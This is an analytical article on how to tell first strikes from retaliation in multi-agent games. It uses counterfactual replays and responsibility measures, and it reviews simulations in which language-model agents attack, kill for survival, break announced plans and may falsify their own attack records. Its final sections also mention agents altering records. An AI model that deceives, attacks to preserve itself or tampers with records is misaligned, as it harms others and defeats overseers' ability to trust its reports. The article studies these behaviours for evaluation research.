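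The but-for test accepts any alternative to the earlier strike, including an action that happens to block the later striker's path, so it is better to choose one replacement, such as standing still, before running the replays. If two agents hit the same victim at once, removing either hit alone may change nothing, so the evaluator has to try removing both as well. The evaluator also needs to decide beforehand whether the later strike counts as the same strike if it still happens but ten steps later.

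### Replaying the beam episode

Triantafyllou and colleagues do not apply their definition to retaliation, so applying it to the earlier beam episode extends their work. In that episode, A hits B, B hits C by mistake, and C hits back. Suppose that B and C fire only after being hit.

| Strike removed | A hits B | B hits C | C hits B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's, step 0 | – | disappears | disappears |
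| B's, step 28 | stays | – | disappears |
| C's, step 54 | stays | stays | – |

Without A's strike, B keeps gathering and never fires at C, so C has nothing to retaliate for. B's strike on C was therefore a response to A's strike, aimed at the wrong agent.

The first row assumes that A has no backup plan. If A stands still at step 0, B is still in front of it at step 1, and A may fire then. B would be frozen anyway and would hit C slightly later than in the original episode. As in the first poisoning example, the evaluator also has to keep A from firing at step 1. This is a contingency, because in the replay A sees that B isn't frozen and might otherwise fire.

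C's injury at step 28 has two actual causes, A's shot and B's shot, because removing either one prevents it. Identifying these causes doesn't show who was responding to whom. The replays show that B was responding to A, because B doesn't shoot when A's shot is removed, but A still shoots when B's is removed.

A strike can also disappear from the replay even though the earlier strike didn't provoke it. Suppose B attacks every agent it sees within range. Without A's hit, B would keep walking, never turn around, and never see C. B's strike on C would disappear, and the evaluator would wrongly label it a response. To check for this, the evaluator can put B where it was at step 28, facing C, but without A's hit. If B still fires, A's attack only caused B to see C.

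### How often the older tests go wrong

Triantafyllou and colleagues compared the definitions in a team version of the card game Goofspiel. In each round, the players see a prize card and all play a card at the same time. The team with the higher total wins the value of the prize. Two agents that followed simple fixed rules played against two opponents that chose partly at random. The researchers took 250 games that the agents failed to win, 50 for each hand size from four to eight cards, and searched for sets of up to four changes that would have led to a win.

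With six cards each, the two agents make 12 choices in a game. In most of these games, the but-for test counted at least three of the 12 choices as parts of causes even though the agent's information state had changed. The Halpern–Pearl test counted at least two such choices. It also produced at least four causes that included more actions than necessary, counting the actions held in place, and most games had at least 13 causes. The but-for test can't produce such oversized causes because its sets are minimal.

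One of their five-card games shows the first mistake. Everyone matches the prize in every round, and the game ends in a 0–0 draw. The agents could have won if agent 0 had played differently in the second and third rounds and agent 1 in the fourth. The but-for test treats all three choices as one cause. But playing a different card in the second round changes agent 0's hand in the third, so its third-round choice becomes a contingency.

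These mistakes affect how much responsibility each agent gets. Under a rule by Hana Chockler and Halpern, an agent's degree of responsibility is

m / k

where m is the number of its actions in the cause and k is the number of actions in the cause and the contingency together. If the agent has a part in several causes, the highest value counts. Triantafyllou and colleagues also tried methods that use all the causes. When they corrected the older definitions, the largest total change in the two agents' degrees was between 50% and 112%, depending on the method. Each agent's degree can change by at most 100%, so the maximum total is 200%. These figures are worst cases, and the average change was smaller. With Chockler and Halpern's rule, removing the unnecessarily large causes changed the degrees in only one of the 250 games.

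The experiment is good evidence that the older tests often count responses as causes in this game. The error rates may be quite different in a fight, because the players here couldn't attack each other and knew only their own hand, the current prize and whether their team was ahead.

Under Chockler and Halpern's rule, an attacker is also less responsible if it had a backup plan. An assassin who poisons the water has a degree of responsibility of 1 if he would have tried only once, but 1/2 if he would have tried again, because the contingency then contains a second action. Triantafyllou and colleagues correct this by leaving an agent's own contingencies out of k. If A would have fired at steps 1, 2 or 3 after holding its fire at step 0, their correction raises its responsibility for B having been hit by step 3 from 1/4 to 1.

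### Several causal models can fit one game

The result of a replay depends on how the noise enters the equations. Suppose B strikes with probability 0.8 if it has been hit and 0.2 if it hasn't, and in one episode B is hit and strikes. In one model, every random draw that makes B strike unprovoked also makes it strike after a hit. B would have struck anyway with probability 0.2/0.8, or 25%, so its strike disappears in 75% of replays. In another model, the draws that make B strike unprovoked are never the ones that make it strike after a hit, so its strike always disappears. Both models predict the same behaviour in ordinary play, so observation can't show which is right.

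Triantafyllou and colleagues choose the Gumbel-Max model. It scores each option by adding a random number to the logarithm of the option's probability, and the option with the highest score happens. A replay keeps the random numbers but uses the new probabilities.

| Chance of striking after a hit | Chance of striking without one | Chance that the strike disappears, all models | With Gumbel-Max |
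|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 75–100% | 75% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 17–83% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0–100% | 0% |

Gumbel-Max has counterfactual stability, which means a replay can change the result only if the intervention made the new result more likely relative to the original one. This gives a sensible answer in the last row, where being hit makes no difference to B. But when an agent has two options and a hit never makes it less likely to strike, Gumbel-Max always gives the lowest figure in the range, so an evaluator who uses it will tend to find fewer responses than one who uses another compatible model.

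With more options, even stable models can disagree. In *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025) give an example in which a process could have moved to state 2 but moved to state 1. They ask how likely it would have been to reach state 2 from a different starting point, where the normal probability is 0.6. Without further assumptions, the answer can be anything from 0 to 1. Gumbel-Max gives 0.65, which they find unreasonable because the failure to reach state 2 should not make it more likely in the replay. Ruling out such an increase, along with unstable models, gives exactly 0.6 in their example. In general, their method gives a range that covers every model consistent with the assumptions.

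The probabilities themselves may also be uncertain. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) extends the method to probabilities estimated from data, and also searches for the smallest set of changed actions that would have produced a better outcome under every compatible model. In the first row of the table, suppose the evaluator knows only that one chance lies between 0.7 and 0.9 and the other between 0.1 and 0.3. The lowest probability that the strike disappears then falls from 75% to 57%. Both papers deal with a single decision-maker that sees the whole state, so their methods would need extending before an evaluator could use them for fights between agents with limited views.

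The problem remains even if the random numbers are saved, because the program's method of choosing actions is itself a causal model. One common method divides the line from 0 to 1 into segments, each as long as one action's probability, and picks the action whose segment contains the random number. Suppose B strikes with probability 0.6 whether or not it was hit, and otherwise gathers after a hit or waits without one. If the program lists striking first, replaying the episode without the hit never removes the strike. If it lists gathering first, then striking, then waiting, the replay removes two thirds of the strikes. B's policy is the same under both orderings.

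### The cost of searching for causes

A single replay takes little compute, but the number of sets of changes to try grows quickly. To label a strike that follows ten others, an evaluator needs ten replays to remove the earlier strikes one at a time, or 1,023 to remove them in every combination. Finding all the causes of an outcome is even harder, because any action by any agent might be part of a cause.

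*Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) uses a form of Monte Carlo tree search. The program tries sets of changes, spends more time on the kinds that have given useful results, and skips any set that contains a smaller one already known to work. For one game of Euchre with ten cards per player, an exhaustive search can take more than 10 billion game steps. The tree search needed at most 420,000 to find the exact degrees of responsibility. When the noise was known, it almost always found the exact answer, and it did so in 96% of runs in the hardest game, Goofspiel with 13 cards.

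An evaluator with only a log usually does not know the noise. For this case, the researchers sampled ten sets of noise values that could have produced the episode and averaged the results. In more than three quarters of the runs, the largest error in any agent's degree was at most 0.25. More computing power would not fully solve this problem, because a log may not contain enough information about the noise. The evaluator could report the counterfactual label in the same way, as the share of sampled replays in which the strike disappears.

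### Agents that would have struck anyway

An agent can have two reasons to strike. Suppose X is going to raid Y for fruit at step 20, and Y hits X at step 15. X also retaliates against anyone who hits it, so it strikes at step 20 for both reasons. If the evaluator removes Y's strike, X still attacks. X's strike therefore counts as first under the counterfactual label, but as a response under the log-order and perception labels.

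The replay is useful for evaluating aggression because it shows that X would have attacked unprovoked. But it gives the wrong answer about who started this fight. Blocking a backup plan doesn't help here, because X had two reasons for the same action, whereas the assassin's backup was a separate action that the evaluator could hold fixed.

The difficulty is similar when two attackers act together. Triantafyllou and Radanovic retell a story by Halpern in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. If the two throws are simultaneous choices, the bottle survives only if both are changed. The definition then makes them a joint cause, and Chockler and Halpern's rule gives each child a degree of responsibility of 1/2. This treats both children as attackers, which fits the definition of a hostile act, but it doesn't show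 whose rock broke the bottle.

### Pre-emptive strikes

An agent may strike because it expects to be attacked. Suppose Y turns towards X and comes within range, and X fires before Y does. If approaching isn't a hostile act, X's shot is a first strike under all three labels, because there is no earlier strike to find in the log, to suspect, or to remove from the replay.

An evaluator can learn more from two other replays. In one, Y walks away instead of approaching, which shows whether X was responding to the approach. In the other, X does not fire, which shows whether Y would have attacked.

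| | Y attacks if X holds its fire | Y does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| X fires only if Y approaches | X pre-empted a real attack | X reacted to a false threat |
| X fires either way | both would have attacked | X attacked without needing a threat |

X's strike still counts as the first under any of these results, because a threat isn't a strike. An evaluator who wants to excuse pre-emption has to decide which threats count, just as one who excuses punishment has to decide which rules count. X also had to decide without seeing the second replay, so a pre-emptive strike may have been reasonable given the evidence X had, even if it was mistaken.

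If X and Y fire in the same step because each expects the other to, both threats were real, but neither agent struck first.

### Responsibility and blame

Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility for harm from blame for it. An agent's degree of responsibility depends on what its actions caused, while its degree of blame also depends on what it believed about the situation. In the beam episode, B is fully responsible for C's injury whatever B believed, but how much blame it deserves depends on how strong its reasons were for suspecting C. The perception label is therefore closer to a judgment of blame, and the counterfactual label is closer to a judgment of cause.

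*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) uses a road accident to explain the idea that being responsible means having had an alternative. A driver brakes at a yellow light, and a lorry hits the car from behind. Either driver could have prevented the crash by choosing differently, although most people would blame only one of them.

A is also fully responsible for C's injury, because C would not have been hit without A's shot. But A may have had no reason to expect B to hit the wrong agent. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) deals with such cases by separating the part of an action's effect that passes through other agents' later decisions from the part that passes through the state of the world.

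In one simulated example, a clinician and an AI system treat a patient with sepsis, and the treatment fails. If the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10, the treatment would have succeeded with an estimated probability of 82%. Keeping the original treatment at step 10 but replacing all later decisions with those that would have followed the override produces about 46% of this effect. The remaining 54% comes from the change in the patient's condition. If the clinician could not have been expected to predict how the AI would respond, leaving out the AI's share reduces the clinician's blame to 73.5% of the total.

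A's shot harmed C only through B's decision to retaliate. By the same reasoning, A is not to blame for C's injury if A could not have predicted B's mistake, though A is still to blame for hitting B.

The method can overlook an agent that gives orders. In another of their experiments, a language model told two other agents which objects to fetch and where to take them. When the researchers made one agent pick up a different object, the language model changed its instructions. The language model still scored zero for its part in the effect, because it could not act on the world directly. A commander that responded to an attack by ordering a strike might get the same score.

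Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, divide responsibility according to what each agent could have prevented. In one example, two cars reach a snowy junction at the same time, neither brakes, and they crash. Braking would have failed with probability 0.2 for the first car and 0.6 for the second. The table gives the lowest possible chance of a crash when some of the cars keep to their choice not to brake.

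| Cars that don't brake | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| both | 1 |
| only the first | 0.6 |
| only the second | 0.2 |
| neither | 0.12 |

Mu and Najib use the Shapley value, which averages how much each car adds to the risk when it is considered first and when it is considered second. The first car adds 0.48 if considered first and 0.8 if second, so its share is 0.64. The second car's share is 0.24. The remaining 0.12 belongs to neither, because the cars could have crashed even if both had braked.

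The cars chose at the same time, so neither was responding to the other, but the first car is more responsible because it was better able to stop. This kind of responsibility can't replace a first-strike label. Mu and Najib also assume that agents choose based only on the current state, so an agent in their model can retaliate only if the state contains some trace of the earlier attack.

An evaluator with incomplete evidence may also want to avoid blaming agents too much. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) studies blame for a group's poor average performance. It proposes a rule called Blackstone consistency, after the legal principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Under this rule, an agent must not get more blame just because the evaluator is unsure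 how the agents make their decisions.

Averaging over sampled noise, as in the tree-search study, doesn't give this protection, because the average can be higher than the agent's true degree. An evaluator could instead use the lowest degree found in any plausible replay. That would protect B if it still attacked C in some replays, but it would also let more real aggressors escape blame. The 2021 experiments showed a similar trade-off, in which methods that assigned more blame in total were typically less robust to uncertainty.

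## Language-model agents that attack each other

A language-model agent receives all its information about an episode as text. At each step, a program sends the model a prompt describing the situation, and the model replies with an action and often a reason for it. Researchers who save the prompts therefore have a readable copy of each agent's information state. A network trained in a grid game also has an information state, but researchers can't simply read its memory.

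Four recent simulations let language-model agents attack each other. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) puts agents on a grid where they starve without energy and can kill each other to get it. *Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a band of hunter-gatherers, some selfish and some moral. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) has six fictional nations fight a war. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) has agents raid their neighbours while using up a shared environment.

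| Simulation | What an agent sees that bears on attacks | What the researchers report |
|---|---|---|
| Survival trials | A list of its attackers, and its own notes from the last three steps | Share of trials with an attack |
| Hunter-gatherers | What others did to it in the last 15 steps, and its own long-term notes | Which moral types survive, and how often each type fights or robs |
| War between six nations | A list of public actions, and a summary by another model | Strikes on civilian and dual-use targets |
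| Raids on neighbours | Its neighbours' holdings and announced targets | Total attacks, and how often agents did what they had announced |

None of the four studies counts first strikes and replies separately, though the logs probably contain enough information to do so.

### What a saved prompt can settle

An evaluator with an agent's saved prompt can search the text for any sign that the target had already attacked. In the beam games, the evaluator had to work out from the rules who was in view, then guess what the agent remembered. Masumori and Ikegami's prompts include a line headed "Attacked by". If that line is empty when an agent strikes, and nothing else in the prompt suggests an attack, the strike is first under the perception label at any reasonable θ. If the target is listed there, the strike is a response. The choice of θ matters only when the evidence is weaker, such as an unexplained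 loss.

Evaluators can also use a saved prompt to correct a mistaken description of the game. Masumori and Ikegami describe each agent's view as 5 × 5 cells, which would reach two cells in each direction, but their sample prompt lists other agents three cells away. An evaluator who relied on the description would wrongly conclude that an agent could not have seen an attacker at that distance.

The evaluator can also delete the report of an attack from a saved prompt, then run the model on the edited prompt many times to see how often the model still attacks. This takes less computation than a full replay because it reruns only a single decision.

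The prompt shows what information the agent had, but not whether the model used it. In the hunter-gatherer simulation, an agent reads about 12,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in a typical step, so it could easily overlook one line about an old attack. The prompt can also contain false information. Bhandary and colleagues deliberately misled their agents by telling them that green industry restores the environment, which it doesn't do in the game. Under the perception label, a false report of an attack would excuse a strike just as a true one would.

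### Attack rates from six trials

In their harshest test, Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. An agent that stands still uses 1 unit a step, so it can last about 20 steps, or longer if it kills the other and takes its energy. The researchers told the agents in the prompt that agents can attack and kill, and that they die when their energy runs out, but didn't instruct them to survive. They tested eight models with this prompt, and again after adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game."

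| Model | Trials with an attack, default prompt | Trials with an attack, "game" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% (5 of 6) | 16.7% (1 of 6) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% (3 of 6) | 50% (3 of 6) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% (3 of 6) | 0% (0 of 6) |
| Each of the other five | 0% (0 of 6) | 0% (0 of 6) |

The paper gives only percentages, so the counts in brackets are an inference. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests sets of six trials, and the figures for sharing energy fit this. Claude Sonnet 4 shared in 16.7% of its trials with the default prompt, with an average of 0.333 shares per trial and a standard deviation of 0.816. Six trials, one with two shares and five with none, produce these figures.

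Six trials are too few to estimate an attack rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o's rate under the default prompt runs from 36% to nearly 100%, and a model that never attacked in six trials could still have a true rate as high as 46%. Even the large drop for GPT-4o could be chance. If six of 12 identical trials ended in an attack, a random division into two groups of six would be at least this uneven about 8% of the time. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the drop may reflect "genuine survival instincts" that weaken when the model thinks it is playing a game, but 12 trials are too few to support that. The result for Gemini 2.5 Flash is also uncertain, because one sentence in the paper gives the opposite result.

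The percentages don't show who attacked first or whether the other agent fought back. In one trial, an agent wrote in its private thoughts that its energy was low and that the other agent had already attacked it. It then told the other agent, "I am forced to attack due to my low energy." It didn't mention the earlier attack, which would have been a better justification than low energy.

It is also unclear how this agent survived to strike back, since the rules describe an attack as killing its target. The first attack may have failed, or the model may have hallucinated it. The "Attacked by" line in the saved prompt should show which. If the other agent is listed there, the strike is a response under the perception label, although the agent might have attacked out of hunger even if unprovoked.

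### An unprovoked attack with a written reason

Zhou and colleagues gave each of their eight agents one of four moral types. Universal agents care about everyone, reciprocal agents about those who care in return, kin-focused agents about their families, and selfish agents only about themselves. In most settings, the agents can see each other's types. The main experiments used GPT-5-mini for every agent.

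In one run with scarce food, agents 7 and 8 were both selfish. At step 2, agent 7 attacked agent 8 and reduced its health from 20 points to 14. Agent 7 wrote that agent 8 would compete with it to reproduce, and concluded, "Must eliminate agent_8 first — same type, most dangerous." It continued to attack from step 4 to step 9. Agent 8 never struck back, and spent its turns proposing joint hunts to the moral agents, who ignored it. Agent 5, which was kin-focused, killed agent 8 at step 10, and agents 4 and 5 killed agent 7 at step 15.

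Every attack by agent 7 on agent 8 is a first strike under the log-order label, because agent 8 never attacked agent 7. Even a simple count of attacks would identify the aggressor in this pair.

Who started the violence in the group is harder to decide. In what appears to be the same run, agent 4, a reciprocal agent, had already proposed at step 1 that the others build up their health and then help eliminate both selfish agents. If recruiting attackers counts as a hostile act, agent 4 committed the episode's first. Zhou and colleagues don't specify whether agent 7 received this message, but agent 7's saved prompt for step 2 would show whether it did. Even if it did, its strike on agent 8 was first under the perception label, because agent 8 had attacked nobody.

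The proposal also affects how an evaluator should judge the killing of agent 7. If agents 4 and 5 knew about agent 7's attacks, their strike counts as a response under the perception label. But agent 4 had wanted agent 7 dead before agent 7 attacked anyone, and the group also killed agent 8, which had done no harm. Agent 7's attacks probably weren't the main reason for either killing.

The prompt for selfish agents states that nothing matters to them except living long and reproducing often, and that they are willing to fight if necessary. Zhou and colleagues describe the hostility between these agents as "entirely emergent" because the prompt contains no instruction to attack each other, but that description is too strong. Agent 7's reason follows closely from the prompt. Agent 8, however, had the same prompt and the same model and never fought. The run shows that such an attack can happen,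 but not how often, and Zhou and colleagues themselves call killings between agents rare.

Unlike players in the simultaneous games, agents in the simulation act one after another within a step, and later agents see what earlier ones have just done. A strike can therefore be a reply to another in the same step, and an evaluator who treated every pair of strikes in a step as a tie would miss some retaliation. The saved prompts show which strikes each agent had seen when it chose its action.

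### Announcing one target and striking another

In Bhandary and colleagues' game, 20 agents play for up to 40 turns. All of them run on GPT-5-mini, and each has about five neighbours. An agent can attack one neighbour per turn. If it has more military units than its target, it wins and takes some of the target's industry. In most of the main experiments, agents also announce whom they will attack next turn, or that they will attack nobody.

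The researchers compared about 18,700 of these announcements with what the agent did on the next turn. In some runs, the prompt explicitly allowed agents to lie.

| Announcement and next act | Without permission to lie | With permission to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Did what it announced | 56% | 35% |
| Named one target, attacked another | 17% | 34% |
| Named a target, attacked nobody | about 26% | about 30% |
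| Promised peace, then attacked | 0.4–2% | 0.4–2% |

Bhandary and colleagues call every mismatch between an agent's announcement and its action a lie. This comparison is more objective than interpreting the agent's private reasoning, but it can't distinguish a lie from a change of plan. Between the announcement and the attack, the agent sees its neighbours' new holdings and announcements, and it may find a better target. When agents had no permission to lie, 44% of their announcements proved false, but some of those may have been sincere.

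An attacker that changes its plan after announcing it misleads the victim as much as one that lies about its plan. In describing the prompts, the researchers don't mention any report of who carried out an attack, so a victim apparently has to infer the attacker from other evidence, including the announcements.

Suppose V has five neighbours. One of them, A, announced an attack on V, and the other four each named somebody else. V then loses some of its industry. Let h be the share of all announcements that are honest threats, and d the share in which the agent names one target and attacks another. Suppose also that every agent has five neighbours, and that an agent that switches targets is equally likely to hit any of the four it didn't name. Each of V's other neighbours is then a quarter as likely to hit V as it is to switch, and there are four of them, so the quarters add up to one. Of the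 attacks that hit V in this position, the share that come from A is

h / (h + d)

If half of the honest announcements are threats and half are promises of peace, this share is 0.28/(0.28 + 0.17), or about 0.62, without permission to lie. With permission, it falls to 0.175/(0.175 + 0.34), or about 0.34. If V strikes A in return, the strike counts as a response under the perception label with θ at 0.6 when lying is not permitted, and as a first strike when it is. Even if every honest announcement were a threat, the share with permission would be only about 0.51, so V would hit a bystander about half the time.

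A promise of peace is better evidence. On the same assumption, an agent that promises peace attacks at most about 10% of the time, so V can largely rule out neighbours that did so.

A successful attacker loses as many military units as its victim had and gains the victim's industry, so V might also learn something from changes in its neighbours' holdings. But V would need the previous turn's figures to notice a change, and an agent apparently sees only current holdings. An evaluator with two consecutive prompts could compare the figures to help identify the real attacker, but should leave that comparison out when applying the perception label, because V could not have made it.

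Announcements did not reduce attacks, which averaged 334 per run with them and 303 without. Some of the additional attacks may have been retaliation against the wrong neighbour or attempts to strike first after a false threat, but the totals don't show whether they were.

### A summary that can misstate who began

In Drinkall's simulation, one language model plays all six nations for 14 turns, each representing a day. Each nation chooses up to three actions a day, in addition to messages, and all the nations choose at the same time. Another model, the "world model", then describes the consequences in fewer than 250 words, and the nations read this description before they choose again.

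The world model has to condense up to 18 actions into a summary, so it can easily give simultaneous events an order. Suppose that two of the nations, Paxon and Novara, bomb each other simultaneously on day 3. If the summary describes Paxon's attack as retaliation for Novara's, every nation will have reason on day 4 to blame Novara alone. This mistake would mislead all six nations in the same way, whereas a misread move in a repeated prisoner's dilemma misleads one player.

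The nations have some protection against such mistakes. According to the template in Drinkall's appendix, each nation's prompt also lists the public actions of previous days, including who performed each one and against whom. A careful agent could see that both raids took place on day 3. If the list and the summary disagree, an evaluator using the perception label has to decide which one the agent should have believed.

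The summary may also reveal private actions that the list hides from uninvolved nations, because the world model receives those actions and has no instruction to leave them out. An evaluator who used only the privacy rules to work out what each nation knew could therefore miss something that the nation had read.

Drinkall scripted every run to begin with one nation, Oceana, launching a surprise attack on its neighbour Eastland and calling it pre-emptive. The models therefore never choose whether to start the war, but they can still strike first within the other 14 pairs of nations. If Paxon then attacks Oceana, the attack counts as a first strike under the log-order label but as a response under the perception label, because every prompt reports Oceana's opening attack. To measure unprovoked aggression, an evaluator could count only strikes on nations that had not yet attacked anyone.

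Drinkall instead measures how often the models attack civilians. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, compared with 1.50 for GPT-4o and 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. The order of strikes hardly matters for this count, since a civilian hospital isn't a lawful target whoever began the war. Across all three models, the share of days on which at least one nation attacked a civilian target rose from 2.5% in the first four turns to 25.3% in the last five. The order matters more for explaining this increase, since the nations may have been retaliating against each other, or the models may have become more willing to attack civilians as the war went on.

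### Stated reasons and the agents' own notes

A written reason is most useful when an evaluator compares it with the prompt. If an agent claims to be retaliating and its prompt reports an attack by the target, the claim is plausible. If the prompt reports no such attack, the agent has made up the grievance or misread something. If the prompt reports an attack but the agent gives only another motive, such as hunger, its strike may have been unrelated to that attack.

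The plausible reason an agent gives for an attack may not be the real cause. GPT-4o's attack rate in the survival trials fell when the researchers added one sentence about a game to the prompt. If that effect is real, the prompt's wording helped cause the attacks. Yet in the thoughts that Masumori and Ikegami quote, the agents gave other reasons, such as low energy, an unanswered message or an earlier attack.

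The simulation procedure can also shape the reason an agent gives. In the simulation by Zhou and colleagues, the model drafts a response and is then told to check that its reasoning is faithful to its moral type. Only the revised response is used. Agent 7's explanation may therefore sound so selfish partly because the model had to make its answer fit a selfish character.

Notes that agents write for themselves need similar caution. The hunter-gatherers receive a system-generated history of the last 15 steps and have a record of older events only if they wrote them down. Their notes include a field for what each other agent did to them. If an agent wrongly records an attack, the false entry can reappear in later prompts and look like evidence. An evaluator who accepted such entries would let agents excuse their own first strikes by inventing provocations. Tracing each entry to the system's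 report of the event is safer.

Agents may also be able to change records outside their notes, and a record that agents can alter is not ground truth. The investigation of OpenAI's agents published in August 2026 by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research is a reminder of this.

The attack rates will become outdated sooner than the methods. The models that attacked in these simulations come from 2024 and 2025, and even the June 2026 study used an August 2025 version of GPT-5-mini. Models from the same period also differed widely. In the survival trials, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials, while GPT-4.1, from the same company, attacked in none. To estimate attack rates for current models, evaluators would need to repeat the tests with far more than six trials per model.
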